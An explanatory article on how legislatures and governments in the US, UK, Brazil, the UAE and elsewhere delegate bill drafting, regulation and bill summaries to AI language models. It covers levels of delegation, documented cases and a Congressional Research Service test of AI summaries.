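# Delegating legislative drafting and policy analysis to AI systems

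## What does it mean to hand lawmaking work to an AI system?

Delegating lawmaking work to an AI system means having it do part of the work of legislators, government officials and their staff. That work includes researching a problem, comparing ways to solve it, writing the legal text, sorting the public's comments on a proposal, and handling constituent correspondence (the letters, emails and requests for help that citizens send their representatives, and the replies). Legislatures and agencies in several countries now use AI for some of these tasks, and the fullest evidence comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026.

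Nearly all the systems used for this work are large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write and analyse text in reply to instructions. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next piece of a text well, and further training makes it follow instructions. When someone asks for a bill, the model writes it one fragment at a time, following patterns in the statutes, rulings and commentary it was trained on. This process can produce a citation to a section that does not exist. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Many current systems search a legal database before they answer, which makes such errors rarer but does not rule them out. De Vrieze's *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* lists hallucination among the known risks for parliaments, along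 with biased training data and dependence on outside vendors.

### From an idea to a statute

Before anyone writes a law, someone has to decide what the problem is and what to do about it. The Scottish Government's *Guidance on instructing Counsel* says that officials traditionally identify the problem, think of possible solutions, compare them and select the most promising. In Britain, civil servants in a ministry do most of this, usually with at least one round of public consultation, and ministers make the choice. According to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a Cabinet committee must agree the policy before the ministry may send drafting instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters. Counsel send back draft clauses, the ministry comments, and they repeat this until both have a final version. Meanwhile, officials write explanatory notes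 and, for most measures that regulate businesses, charities or public services, an impact assessment.

Lawyers who turn a legislator's or government's policy into legally exact text are generally called legislative counsel. In the US Congress, they work for the legislature itself. The House of Representatives has an office that drafts bills and amendments at members' request, although no House rule requires members to use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*. State legislatures have similar offices. According to the Oregon Office of the Legislative Counsel, drafters discuss an idea in depth with its sponsor and research statutes, court decisions and administrative rules. Sometimes they have to tell the sponsor that the idea would violate the constitution.

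These conversations matter because drafting raises policy questions that nobody had settled. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2025) lists the main ones: whom the policy covers, who will run it, what happens to people who ignore it, when it starts and which existing laws have to change. Whether or not the sponsor ever hears these questions, whoever writes the text answers them, deciding, for example, whether a rule for "the States" also covers the District of Columbia or whether a rule about "Federal funds" covers loan guarantees.

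Once the bill is public, elected members take over. In Britain, each House debates its general principles, examines it clause by clause in committee and considers further changes. Ministers, opposition parties and ordinary members can all propose amendments, according to the UK government's guide. If the two Houses disagree, the bill passes back and forth until they agree on one text or the bill fails. The agreed text becomes law when the monarch formally assents. Ministries and parliamentary committees may review the law years later to see whether it worked.

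### From a statute to a US regulation

Congress leaves the details of many statutes to government agencies, partly for their technical expertise, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. A valid regulation binds people just as a statute does. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,441 regulations in 2025, compared with 68 acts of Congress.

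The default procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, takes public comments and answers the significant ones before the rule becomes final. An agency may begin because a statute requires it, or after an accident, a petition, a lawsuit or a presidential order. Agency staff write the regulatory text and a preamble that explains the legal authority, the data and the reasoning. For significant rules they must also estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives, usually in a regulatory impact analysis, which also estimates how the effects are distributed. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, then reviews significant proposals before the public sees them, partly to make sure they fit the President's policy.

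Anyone may comment, generally for 30 to 60 days. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency may not decide by counting supporters and opponents. It must base its decision on the record of comments, data, expert opinion and facts. In the final rule, the agency must respond to the major criticisms and explain why it did not choose other options. OIRA reviews significant rules a second time at this stage. Congress can later overturn the rule through a fast-track resolution, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step.

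The Trump administration shortened parts of this route in 2025. As Dobkin and colleagues report, it cut the maximum OIRA review of deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, and to 14 where the agency considers the old rule unlawful on its face. An October memorandum encouraged agencies to repeal such rules without public comment, under a legal exception for "good cause". But the President also added a step for independent agencies, requiring them for the first time to send their drafts to OIRA. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, warned that the faster reviews would reduce analytical rigour and accountability. Faster reviews also give people outside the drafting team less time to catch mistakes, which matters more if a machine wrote the draft.

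### Why legal text is unforgiving

Suppose thieves keep stealing household water meters for the metal, and the water utility bills each household for a new one. A legislator wants a bill that stops the charge. She can state the idea in one sentence, but the bill's text has to be consistent with existing law.

Suppose an existing water act defines "customer" as the registered owner of the property. A bill that inserts the words "the utility may not charge a customer for replacing a stolen meter" then protects landlords but not the tenant who pays the water bill. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel explains to its clients that new material placed in an old statute comes under that statute's definitions, enforcement provisions and other general clauses. References in the inserted text also point to the old act, so "this Act" means the old act and "section 5" means the old act's section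 5, not the bill's.

Small word choices can also change what a law covers. In US federal drafting, "means" limits a term to the definition given, while "includes" lets it cover other things. If the bill says that "meter" *means* the measuring device, the utility can go on charging the household for the valve that disappeared with it. If the bill says "includes", the household can at least argue that "meter" covers the valve.

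Even finding the right text to amend takes care. US federal statutes exist both as the acts Congress passed and in the United States Code, which arranges them by subject, usually with different section numbers. A bill must cite the Code for titles that Congress has enacted as law, and the original act for the others. The official printed text of the original act does not include later amendments. A language model's training text very likely included both versions, and a citation to the wrong one reads as smoothly as a citation to the right one. An amending instruction that points to the wrong paragraph may change the wrong provision, or nothing at all.

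### Five degrees of delegation

The degree of delegation is how much of a task people leave to AI. It has five levels, from having the AI look things up to letting it act without case-by-case approval, and people could handle the water-meter bill at any of them.

1. AI looks up and summarises. The legislator's aide asks a model how other places handle stolen meters and what the current act lets the utility charge. People write every word of the bill. An invented precedent could still mislead them, but they can look it up.
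2. AI checks a human's draft. Legislative counsel write the bill, and the model's output warns that "customer" leaves out tenants. Counsel decide what to do about it. The risk lies in what the check misses, since a clean result discourages a second look.
3. AI writes a first draft that a human reworks. The aide types a two-line request and gets a complete bill. It gives the utility 30 days to install a new meter and obliges the household to file a police report first. The aide asked for neither. Both provisions may be sensible, but they stay in the bill unless someone notices them and takes them out.
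4. AI sets a default that stands unless a human overturns it. The model's text goes onto the committee's agenda and moves forward on Friday unless a member or counsel objects. Silence counts as consent, so a busy week has the same effect as approval.
5. AI acts without case-by-case approval. The legislature still votes on the bill, but the bill gives an AI system standing authority over what follows, such as adjusting the utility's compensation each year, repairing cross-references when the act changes and publishing the new version. Officials read a report every few months.

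A degree describes how people actually carry out a single step of the work, so one bill can combine several degrees. An aide who forwards a model's first draft unread has moved the drafting from degree 3 to degree 4, regardless of the office's policy. Officially, parliaments have stayed near the bottom of the scale. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a December 2024 review in which every documented parliamentary use was purely assistive, and a 2024 survey in which 3 per cent of parliaments used AI to draft bills and manage amendments. Such figures would not include members who privately consult a chatbot.

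### Who writes the law already

Few elected officials write their own bills, so delegating lawmaking work to AI extends an existing practice. Civil servants and legislative counsel are the most visible of the people who already do this work, and private contractors are less visible. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022) describes private firms sorting public comments, preparing regulatory impact analyses and writing initial drafts of regulations. Federal procurement rules reserve "determining" the content of a regulation to government employees, but allow contractors to help develop it under closer supervision.

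Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?* calls the line between drafting a regulation and determining policy quite blurry in practice. It found about 380 firms with contracts for such work between 2001 and 2021, at an average of $26 million a year for regulatory analysis and $13 million for cost-benefit studies, and it treats these sums as only the visible part of the spending. The largest contractor, Tetra Tech, earned nearly all of this income from the Environmental Protection Agency while advertising help for private clients in complying with the agency's water rules. ACUS recommends that agencies disclose a contractor's role in a rule when the work comes close to deciding policy. Dooling and Potter's *Regulatory Body Shops* warns that relying on contractors can also weaken an agency's reasoning and, over the years, its capacity to write rules. The same concern applies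 to relying on an AI system.

Lobby groups go further and supply the whole text. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, *USA TODAY* and *The Arizona Republic* published a two-year investigation of model bills, which companies, industry groups and think tanks write for legislators to introduce under their own names. The two newspapers compared nearly a million bills by computer and found at least 10,000 near-complete copies of model bills in eight years, more than 2,100 of which became law. *USA TODAY* interviewed more than 50 sponsors, and half knew that they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill themselves. One Pennsylvania representative had put his name to 72 copied bills after seeing only short memos that left out the wording and the author. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting bureau said that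 it often copied directly from models and left the decision to the legislator.

This record bears on the objection that AI would separate legislators from their own laws, because for some offices the realistic alternative to an AI draft is a lobbyist's. In the investigation, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez said that less experienced lawmakers rely more on model bills because they know their general convictions but not how to turn them into legislation. A language model could help them do that without a corporate client behind the text, though its drafts may have their own biases.

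### What may differ with AI

The most obvious change is speed. When the British government reviewed its water sector in 2025, an AI tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 public submissions into themes in about two hours, for £240, according to government figures cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. Because checking took about eleven times as long as sorting, an office that wants further savings will look at the checking first.

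Because AI makes text easier to produce, it also increases the amount that legislatures and agencies receive. The Italian Senate once faced millions of amendments meant to obstruct a single bill. Bar-Siman-Tov uses this example to show that language models make such floods easier to produce but also help staff group and order the amendments. Public comment can be flooded in the same way. A US agency can answer ten thousand identical postcards with one response, but if it receives ten thousand distinct and plausible objections, it must respond to the major ones, and finding those may itself require AI.

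A small number of companies build the leading language models, whereas hundreds of firms share the market for rulemaking contracts and model bills come from rival camps. A tendency in one model, such as proposing fines rather than licences, could therefore appear in many legislatures at once. It would also be harder to detect than a lobby group's work. The 2019 investigation matched identical wording and missed bills that borrowed only an idea, and a language model can express the same idea in different words every time. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that once AI is central to the process, an outage, a sudden change to the model or pressure from the vendor can alter decisions.

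The last difference is that nobody can be questioned about the wording. When Colorado's legislature considered a model bill on asbestos lawsuits in 2017, its sponsor had not written it and left the explanation to "my experts". One of them was a lawyer who had worked on the model legislation for its backers. A legislator was able to press him on why a 26-page bill needed such confusing language, and she then voted against it. A language model can also generate an explanation of a clause on request, but that explanation is new text and may have little to do with how the clause came about. De Vrieze argues that if members and staff cannot find out how a tool reached a conclusion, its output cannot legitimately inform their scrutiny of a law. An office can partly make up for this by choosing to keep the instructions it typed, the drafts it received and the name of the person who accepted each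 one. Few lobbyists' drafts come with such a complete record.

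## Which legislatures and governments use AI to write laws?

### The first demonstrations

The earlier example of stolen water meters is based on a real case. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, wanted to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen meters. He typed a 49-word request into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which produced a proposal with a written justification within seconds. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that he submitted it to the council without changing it or telling anyone where it came from. The 36-member council approved it unanimously. Rosário revealed its origin about a week after the ordinance took effect, and said it would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed this earlier.

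According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), the first draft broke off at ChatGPT's length limit. Rosário noticed only when the council's drafting office told him, and he went back to ChatGPT for the rest. The draft also included a policy he had not requested, which exempted the property owner from water bills until the new meter arrived. He liked the idea and kept it. This was nominally degree 3, a first draft for a human to rework, but it came close to degree 4 because nobody reworked the text and it stood unless someone objected. The drafting office caught the missing articles, as it would with any bill. But waiving water bills is a political choice, and the councillors who voted for it did not know that it had come from a chatbot.

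Rosário defended the method by pointing out that councillors often copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws from the internet. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called the case a "dangerous precedent" but changed his mind after reading more about the technology.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, had tried something more modest in January 2023, when he told ChatGPT to write, in his name, a resolution supporting attention to AI in Congress. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the resolution, which has four general paragraphs about AI's promise and Congress's responsibilities, followed by one sentence of support. A resolution of this kind creates no law, so the draft did not have to fit any existing statute.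 ProPublica's *H.RES.66* (2023) lists no action after its referral to the House science committee.

The same year, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold tested ChatGPT on a harder task, drafting a bill to regulate AI models. He said it supplied 70 per cent of what his office needed. Unlike Rosário, he wanted people to know he had used it, and he called for a watermark on any text ChatGPT generates.

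All three politicians were partly trying to draw attention to the technology. Most use since then has been less publicized and harder to document. The table lists the main cases and separates working systems from tests and plans. The degrees refer to the five-step scale, from looking things up (1) to acting without case-by-case approval (5).

| Where | What AI does | Degree | Status in late 2026 |
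|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Research, summaries, speeches, some draft amendments | 1 to 3 | In use |
| US state legislatures | Research, comparison of bills, some draft bills | 1 to 3 | In use |
| UK government | Mostly checks of human drafts | 2 | In use |
| Brazil, Chamber of Deputies | Analysis and sorting of legislative documents | 1 | In use, expanding |
| Italy, Chamber of Deputies | Summaries of amendments, checks against drafting standards | 1 to 2 | Project under way |
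| New Zealand | First drafts of explanatory notes | 3 | Tested in 2025 |
| Estonia | Checks of bills for errors | 2 | Proposed |
| United Arab Emirates | Search for gaps in the law, draft amendments | 3, possibly higher | In development |

### The US Congress

Both chambers of Congress allow members and staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The fullest account is a *Washington Post* investigation from August 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Its reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members and obtained the chambers' internal policies. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 and made them available to offices in January 2026. Roughly half were in use by the summer, but this is a poor measure of overall AI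 use because many staff prefer other chatbots. One former senior Republican aide said his office had subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and staff used them however they liked.

Much of this work is research. While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes. Other uses come closer to the legal text. A Republican aide said he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, which is degree 3 if he reworks the drafts. The subcommittee he works for has also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. These uses don't directly produce legal text, but the choice of witnesses affects what members hear before they decide.

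Congressional offices use AI very differently. Sydney Broome, press secretary to a Louisiana Democrat, saves three or four hours a week by having Claude find local reporters and their contact details, but she will not use it for anything that goes out under her boss's name. Another Democratic aide was exploring ways to have a model write in his boss's voice by feeding it the lawmaker's past statements. People familiar with the House's operations told the *Post* that one reason to move fast was that the executive branch was adopting AI everywhere, and Congress could not oversee it properly if it fell behind.

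In June 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, accidentally revealed that it had used Claude to summarise an amendment. The amendment, one of hundreds proposed for the annual defence bill that summer, would have required the Pentagon to designate its activities at the southern border as a named operation. The published summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:", which a staff member had copied along with the chatbot's answer. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1641*.

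Luna first said that most staff use AI, then that her office had used it only for "spellcheck" on the summary and never drafts legislation with it, according to The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment*. The leftover text gives her some support because it describes the amendment as identical to a bill from the previous Congress, so the legal wording probably existed already. If her account is right, the case belongs at degree 1 or 2. Who writes the summaries still matters, because few members can read hundreds of amendments in full and many will see only the summary. The case also shows how poor the evidence is, since nobody outside the office would have known if the staff member had copied a few words fewer.

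Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by Penta Group, a consultancy, of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. The most common purposes were background research (42 per cent), writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40 per cent) and brainstorming (34 per cent). The share who said that AI informs their view of a topic rose from 17 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, about the same as the shares for experts and web searches. If that is right, AI may affect policy more through what officials read before they decide than through the clauses it drafts. The overall figures do not separate Congress from the agencies.

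### US state legislatures

The most widely cited figure for the states comes from surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan association of the country's legislatures. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* reports that 44 per cent of legislative staff surveyed used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024. Will Clark of the NCSL thinks the real share is higher, because the survey counts only people "willing to admit that they're using this". The survey also includes any use at work, so a researcher who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email counts the same as a lawyer who has it draft a bill. The increase between the two years is more informative than the 44 per cent figure itself. NCSL slides from April 2024 report that staff were using AI in at least 8 states and considering it in at least 20.

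Fewer surveys cover legislators themselves. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of Ohio's legislature answered an anonymous poll, and most of those 40 said they used AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Members interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

Many state legislators work part-time and have no staff of their own, which helps explain AI's appeal. Kent Roe, a Republican in South Dakota's House, is a farmland appraiser who legislates for up to 40 days a year. About 60 staff members serve the state's whole legislature. Roe told The Economist (*Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking*, 2026) that he uses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to refine his bills, find similar laws in other states and run what he calls a "constitutional stress test". He also has AI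 help write parts of bills, so his use covers the first three degrees.

Roe runs all his bill drafts through Grok and repeats his questions to see whether the answers agree. If ten attempts give ten different answers, he told News From The States, "you know it's not working". This is a sensible test for random errors, but it will not catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misreading of a statute that is common in its training text. His colleague Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator, uses AI for nearly everything, including writing legislation, and says she can now tell which floor speeches came from a chatbot.

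KXCV (2026) reports that Nick Hoheisel, a Republican state representative in Kansas, pastes a bill's text into an AI chatbot and asks which other states have enacted it. He began using AI soon after ChatGPT became popular, and it has given him false information, most often about case law. He also worries that chatbots discourage independent thought, and notes that constituents elected him, not Claude or ChatGPT.

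AI can influence a bill even at the lowest degree of delegation. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House, was using language models to find out how other states protect the personal data they hold when she was led to a California law, as McQue recounts in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved, then introduced a bill based on the Californian one. People did the rest of the work, but the search result determined which state Vermont's bill would copy.

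Priestley also uses AI to check lobbyists' claims while they are testifying, and says she has caught some lying. This is modest evidence that AI could make legislators less dependent on outside interests. Lobbyists have the same tools, though. Policy staff in Vermont have told her they worry that lobbyists will give AI-written amendments directly to a committee, so the text could pass without legislative counsel reviewing it. She knows of no case where this has happened.

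Some legislatures have bought AI systems for everyone instead of leaving members to find their own. In its 2025 session, the Iowa House introduced Legible, a commercial platform for legislative work. Staff from both parties used it to track more than 2,000 bills and ask questions about a bill's text, which is degree 1. McNally of the POPVOX Foundation, which advises legislatures on technology, has heard that the Massachusetts legislature gave its staff Copilot in summer 2025 without announcing it.

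None of these states lets an AI draft go straight to a vote. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's legislative research council, told The Economist that lawyers, editors and researchers still review bills that members prepare with AI. This keeps the process at degree 3, at least while those reviewers have enough time to change the drafts.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers have had to describe their use of AI on the record in answer to written questions from members of Parliament. In a May 2026 reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister for the Cabinet Office, said that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts". This use is degree 2, and a lead human drafter remains responsible for producing the text. He did not rule out AI-written passages and gave no figure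 for the number of bills involved.

In April 2026, the science department answered a question about whether it had used AI to draft legislation or policy in the past year. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that officials use approved tools such as Copilot across their work, and that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation or policy. But ministers rarely draft legislation. Civil servants and Parliamentary Counsel do, and Narayan did not say whether the department's officials had used Copilot for it.

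The House of Commons' Public Bill Office helps individual members draft amendments and private members' bills, which are bills from members who are not ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026) reports an answer from Nick Smith, who spoke for the commission that runs the House. He said that the office's staff have access to Copilot, as does everyone with a parliamentary account, and that the House keeps no record of whether or when they use it. Members take responsibility for the text they present, but may have no way to find out whether AI suggested a clause.

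### Brazil, Italy, New Zealand and Estonia

Two years after the Porto Alegre ordinance, Brazil's national parliament was taking a more orderly approach. Stokel-Walker reports that the Chamber of Deputies has a program called Ulysses that analyses and classifies legislative documents. In early 2026 the Chamber was introducing an internal chatbot, Ulysses Chat, and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT, with a promise of strong security and transparency. Classifying documents is degree 1. But once staff have a general chatbot, the institution no longer decides the degree of delegation, because the same chatbot can summarise a bill or write one.

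Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project called GENAI4LEX-B, which summarises committee amendments (degree 1) and checks bills against the official drafting standards (degree 2). Drafting standards suit automatic checking because they are explicit, so staff can look up the rule and see whether a warning was right.

New Zealand has tested delegating more of the work to AI, but on a less risky text. In 2025 its Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested a system that writes first drafts of explanatory notes, which accompany a bill and describe in plain language what each clause does. The notes are not law, although readers rely on them and courts sometimes consult them. The task suits a language model because the person who wrote the clause can tell whether the note describes it correctly. Even so, the office raised concerns about over-reliance and data sovereignty,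 meaning a country's control over its own data. The test was a proof of concept, so it does not show that New Zealand's bills now carry AI-written notes.

In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool for finding errors in legislation, and it flagged problems in a text that let online casinos avoid tax. The loophole cost the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills for such errors. This would be degree 2, and as of February 2026 it was only a suggestion. This is a good argument for a second check, but we can't tell from one success how many false alarms the tool raised or how many errors it missed.

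All these countries publish their laws online, which much of the world does not do systematically. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, told The Gleaner (*Drafting law in the age of AI*) that many Caribbean laws are hard to find on the internet. A chatbot asked about them has to rely on news stories that mention the legislation. Daley thinks drafters, who are chronically scarce, could use AI as a starting point if they check its output very carefully. AI may therefore give the least reliable help to the countries with the worst shortages of drafters.

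### The United Arab Emirates: what the government plans

In every case so far, a person decides that a law needs writing or changing and then turns to AI for help. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a system that would also look for laws that need changing. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the UAE announced on 14 April 2025 that it would use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said that the system would make lawmaking faster and more precise. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office in the cabinet's general secretariat is in charge of the system.

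The system would be built on a database that combines federal and local laws, court rulings and data from government services. The Decoder adds that officials want to connect it to research institutions abroad to compare UAE law with international practice. At a briefing for officials in May 2025, the government explained that the number of regulations has grown, some repeat or overlap, and keeping track of them all has become very difficult (UAE Legislation, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025).

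Suppose, for example, that a law requires couriers to renew a permit every year. Licensing data show that a third of them miss the deadline, and court records show hundreds of disputed fines. The system would link both facts to the article that sets the deadline, propose an amendment extending the permit to two years, and simulate effects such as fewer fines and less income from fees. Specialists would review the draft, and the responsible authorities would approve and issue it. The system would then measure whether couriers renew on time, and the results could lead to another proposal.

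Officials expect this loop to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70 per cent, which they described at the May briefing as going from months to weeks. The figure is a target, not a measurement. The effect would also depend on where the time is saved, since searching for related laws faster does little harm, but cutting time from consultation removes the chance for people to object.

The government described the design more fully in a white paper that it presented in Davos in January 2026. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) names Presight, a company in the Emirati AI group G42, and the consultancy PwC as partners. PwC says it is helping to design the system. Private firms are thus helping to build a system for making laws, which is a larger role than that of the US contractors who help with one regulation at a time.

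The white paper centres on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the whole body of law that changes as the law does. It is also supposed to cover the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, even though these have their own commercial laws and courts. Users could ask which laws apply to a situation, or how a planned law would interact with existing ones. The twin would also reveal gaps and conflicts, and let AI draft legislation for review within limits that humans set.

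Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* lists the principles that are supposed to govern the UAE's project. They include human oversight, continuous improvement, transparency, and secure and ethical use. Another principle is to put the coherence and clarity of legislation ahead of "faster law", which fits awkwardly with the project's best-known promise, speed. The white paper also introduces a framework called "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", under which AI assists legislators and humans decide at every critical point.

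This description would put the drafting at degree 3. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which points are "critical". According to the white paper, feedback from the system could prompt "local adjustments" to existing legislation. If officials come to regard most adjustments as minor and approve them with little scrutiny, those changes will have moved to degree 4. The May 2025 plan also includes monitoring and immediate enforcement of laws through direct links to government databases. Human legislators would be responsible for approving and issuing regulations, but automatic enforcement would be degree 5.

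Even if humans approve every amendment, a system that scans all the laws and proposes changes strongly influences which problems they spend time on. It will repeatedly flag problems that appear in court rulings and service data, but it may entirely miss those of people who never go to court or use a government service.

### The United Arab Emirates: what exists so far

By late 2026 the government had created the office, published the white paper and briefed its officials. On 20 November that year Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that the government was still developing the system and hoped to open it to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, says that she repeated the aim of a speed-up of up to 70 per cent, nineteen months after the first announcement. She described AI agents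 that would link laws with rulings, services and public opinion, find gaps and propose drafts for specialists to review. Neither the official release on the white paper nor Al Bayan's report of her speech names a law that the system has drafted.

The UAE's record gives reasons for both caution and confidence. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *UAE establishes federal authority for artificial intelligence and data* (2026) that the government formally announced the Emirates Data Office, but the office never became fully operational and is now part of a new authority. But the country's Regulations Lab, which tests technologies that existing law does not fit, oversaw trials of driverless vehicles, and Al Hammadi says these vehicles now operate commercially.

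The UAE also changes its laws quickly without the new system. Al Hammadi said in January 2026 that the country had amended 90 per cent of its laws in the previous four years, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026). The Regulatory Intelligence Office did not exist for most of that time. If lawmaking speeds up further after 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused.

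In December 2026 the UAE government issued a federal decree-law that requires human review of the decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI generates, and bars AI systems from assuming the functions of public authorities or their power to decide (The National, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*, 2026). This agrees with Al Hammadi's earlier statement in Davos that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

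Other plans will make that rule harder to follow. In her November speech, Al Hammadi said that if an AI agent processes and issues a trade licence, for example, the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a wrong decision. She also said the government wants to move half of its work to AI agents within two years. Reviewing each decision would use up much of the time saved, so officials will be tempted to review decisions in bulk.

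The people who keep this authority are mostly unelected. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, and the seven rulers form its highest body. The cabinet prepares federal laws. The Federal National Council, the closest body to a parliament, has 40 members, half appointed by the rulers and half elected by voters whom the emirates select. The council debates bills and can recommend changes, but it cannot stop a law that the rulers want. Human oversight in the UAE therefore means oversight by officials who answer to the rulers, and even if it worked perfectly, voters would not control the text. A 70 per cent gain in the UAE also would not carry over easily to a country where an elected parliament can reject bills, because much of the lawmaking time in such a country is spent winning parliament's consent.

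## How good are the bills and summaries that AI writes?

Few legislatures that use AI have published any measurement of how good its output is. The main exception is the US Congress, whose nonpartisan research arm, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), tried six language models over two years to summarise about 1,000 bills. CRS director Karen Donfried told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

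### The Congressional Research Service test

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation. *Mix and Match*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter article, says that the twelve analysts who do this work cannot keep up, so thousands of bills have a late summary or none. The analysts published 5,407 summaries in fiscal 2025, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). CRS is part of the Library, and in *Statement of Robert R. Newlen* (2026), the acting Librarian called bill summaries its top priority for AI.

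Summarising a bill is difficult because, as Donfried said at the hearing, a summary also has to show how the bill would change the law. Suppose a bill's only change is to replace "30 days" with "60 days" in section 12(b) of a housing act. A useful summary has to explain that tenants now have 30 days to appeal against an eviction and would get 60, but that explanation isn't in the bill. A model without access to the housing act has to rely on what it learned in training.

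CRS staff reviewed the summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Roughly, a summary had to describe the bill and related law correctly, make sense as a whole, cover what matters, and avoid taking sides. A summary that says a bill "protects" tenants from landlords could fail on objectivity even if every detail is accurate.

The test therefore measured how often CRS could publish a model's summary under its own name. It did not measure how often the models made things up, because a summary with an invented provision and a summary with one loaded adjective both count as failures. Donfried did not break down the failures by standard. She also did not say how long an analyst would need to repair a typical failure, which is what matters if the aim is to clear a backlog. The test had no human comparison either, and some of the CRS analysts' own first drafts would presumably fail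 the same review.

Pooling the results hides any difference between the models. First Branch Forecast and the legislative news service Legis1 both report 3,000 summaries. Six models that each summarised all 1,000 bills would have produced 6,000, so at least some models covered only part of the set. Three per cent of 3,000 is 90 summaries. If each model wrote 500 and the five older ones never met the standards, the newest could have met them up to 90 times out of 500, or 18 per cent, without changing the overall result. That would still be poor, but six times the published figure. If the models improved over the period, the average understates the latest one's performance.

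The test may also be out of date. First Branch Forecast notes that Donfried's written testimony placed it in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) fits this date, reporting that CRS was already developing five models to summarize bills in March 2024. If that date is right, the test included none of the leading models of 2026. CRS also used free versions of popular products, which are often weaker than the paid ones. The result is good evidence against publishing the unedited output of free chatbots from that period, but it doesn't show how far a congressional office can trust the model it pays for today.

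Nobody has published a retest. CRS plans to spend twelve months of fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot. Meanwhile, it has split the work of producing a summary into steps and looked for those that AI could take over. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that one of the first such steps is identifying which bills are heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarise those first. This is degree 1 on the five-step scale, and analysts would still write the summaries.

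CRS also wants $1.6 million a year for five data specialists and related costs, part of the Library's $5.4 million request for a platform to train models on legislative data. This gave Donfried a reason to stress how badly the public tools had done. Her figure may still be right, but her incentive is a reason to publish the full results so that others can check them.

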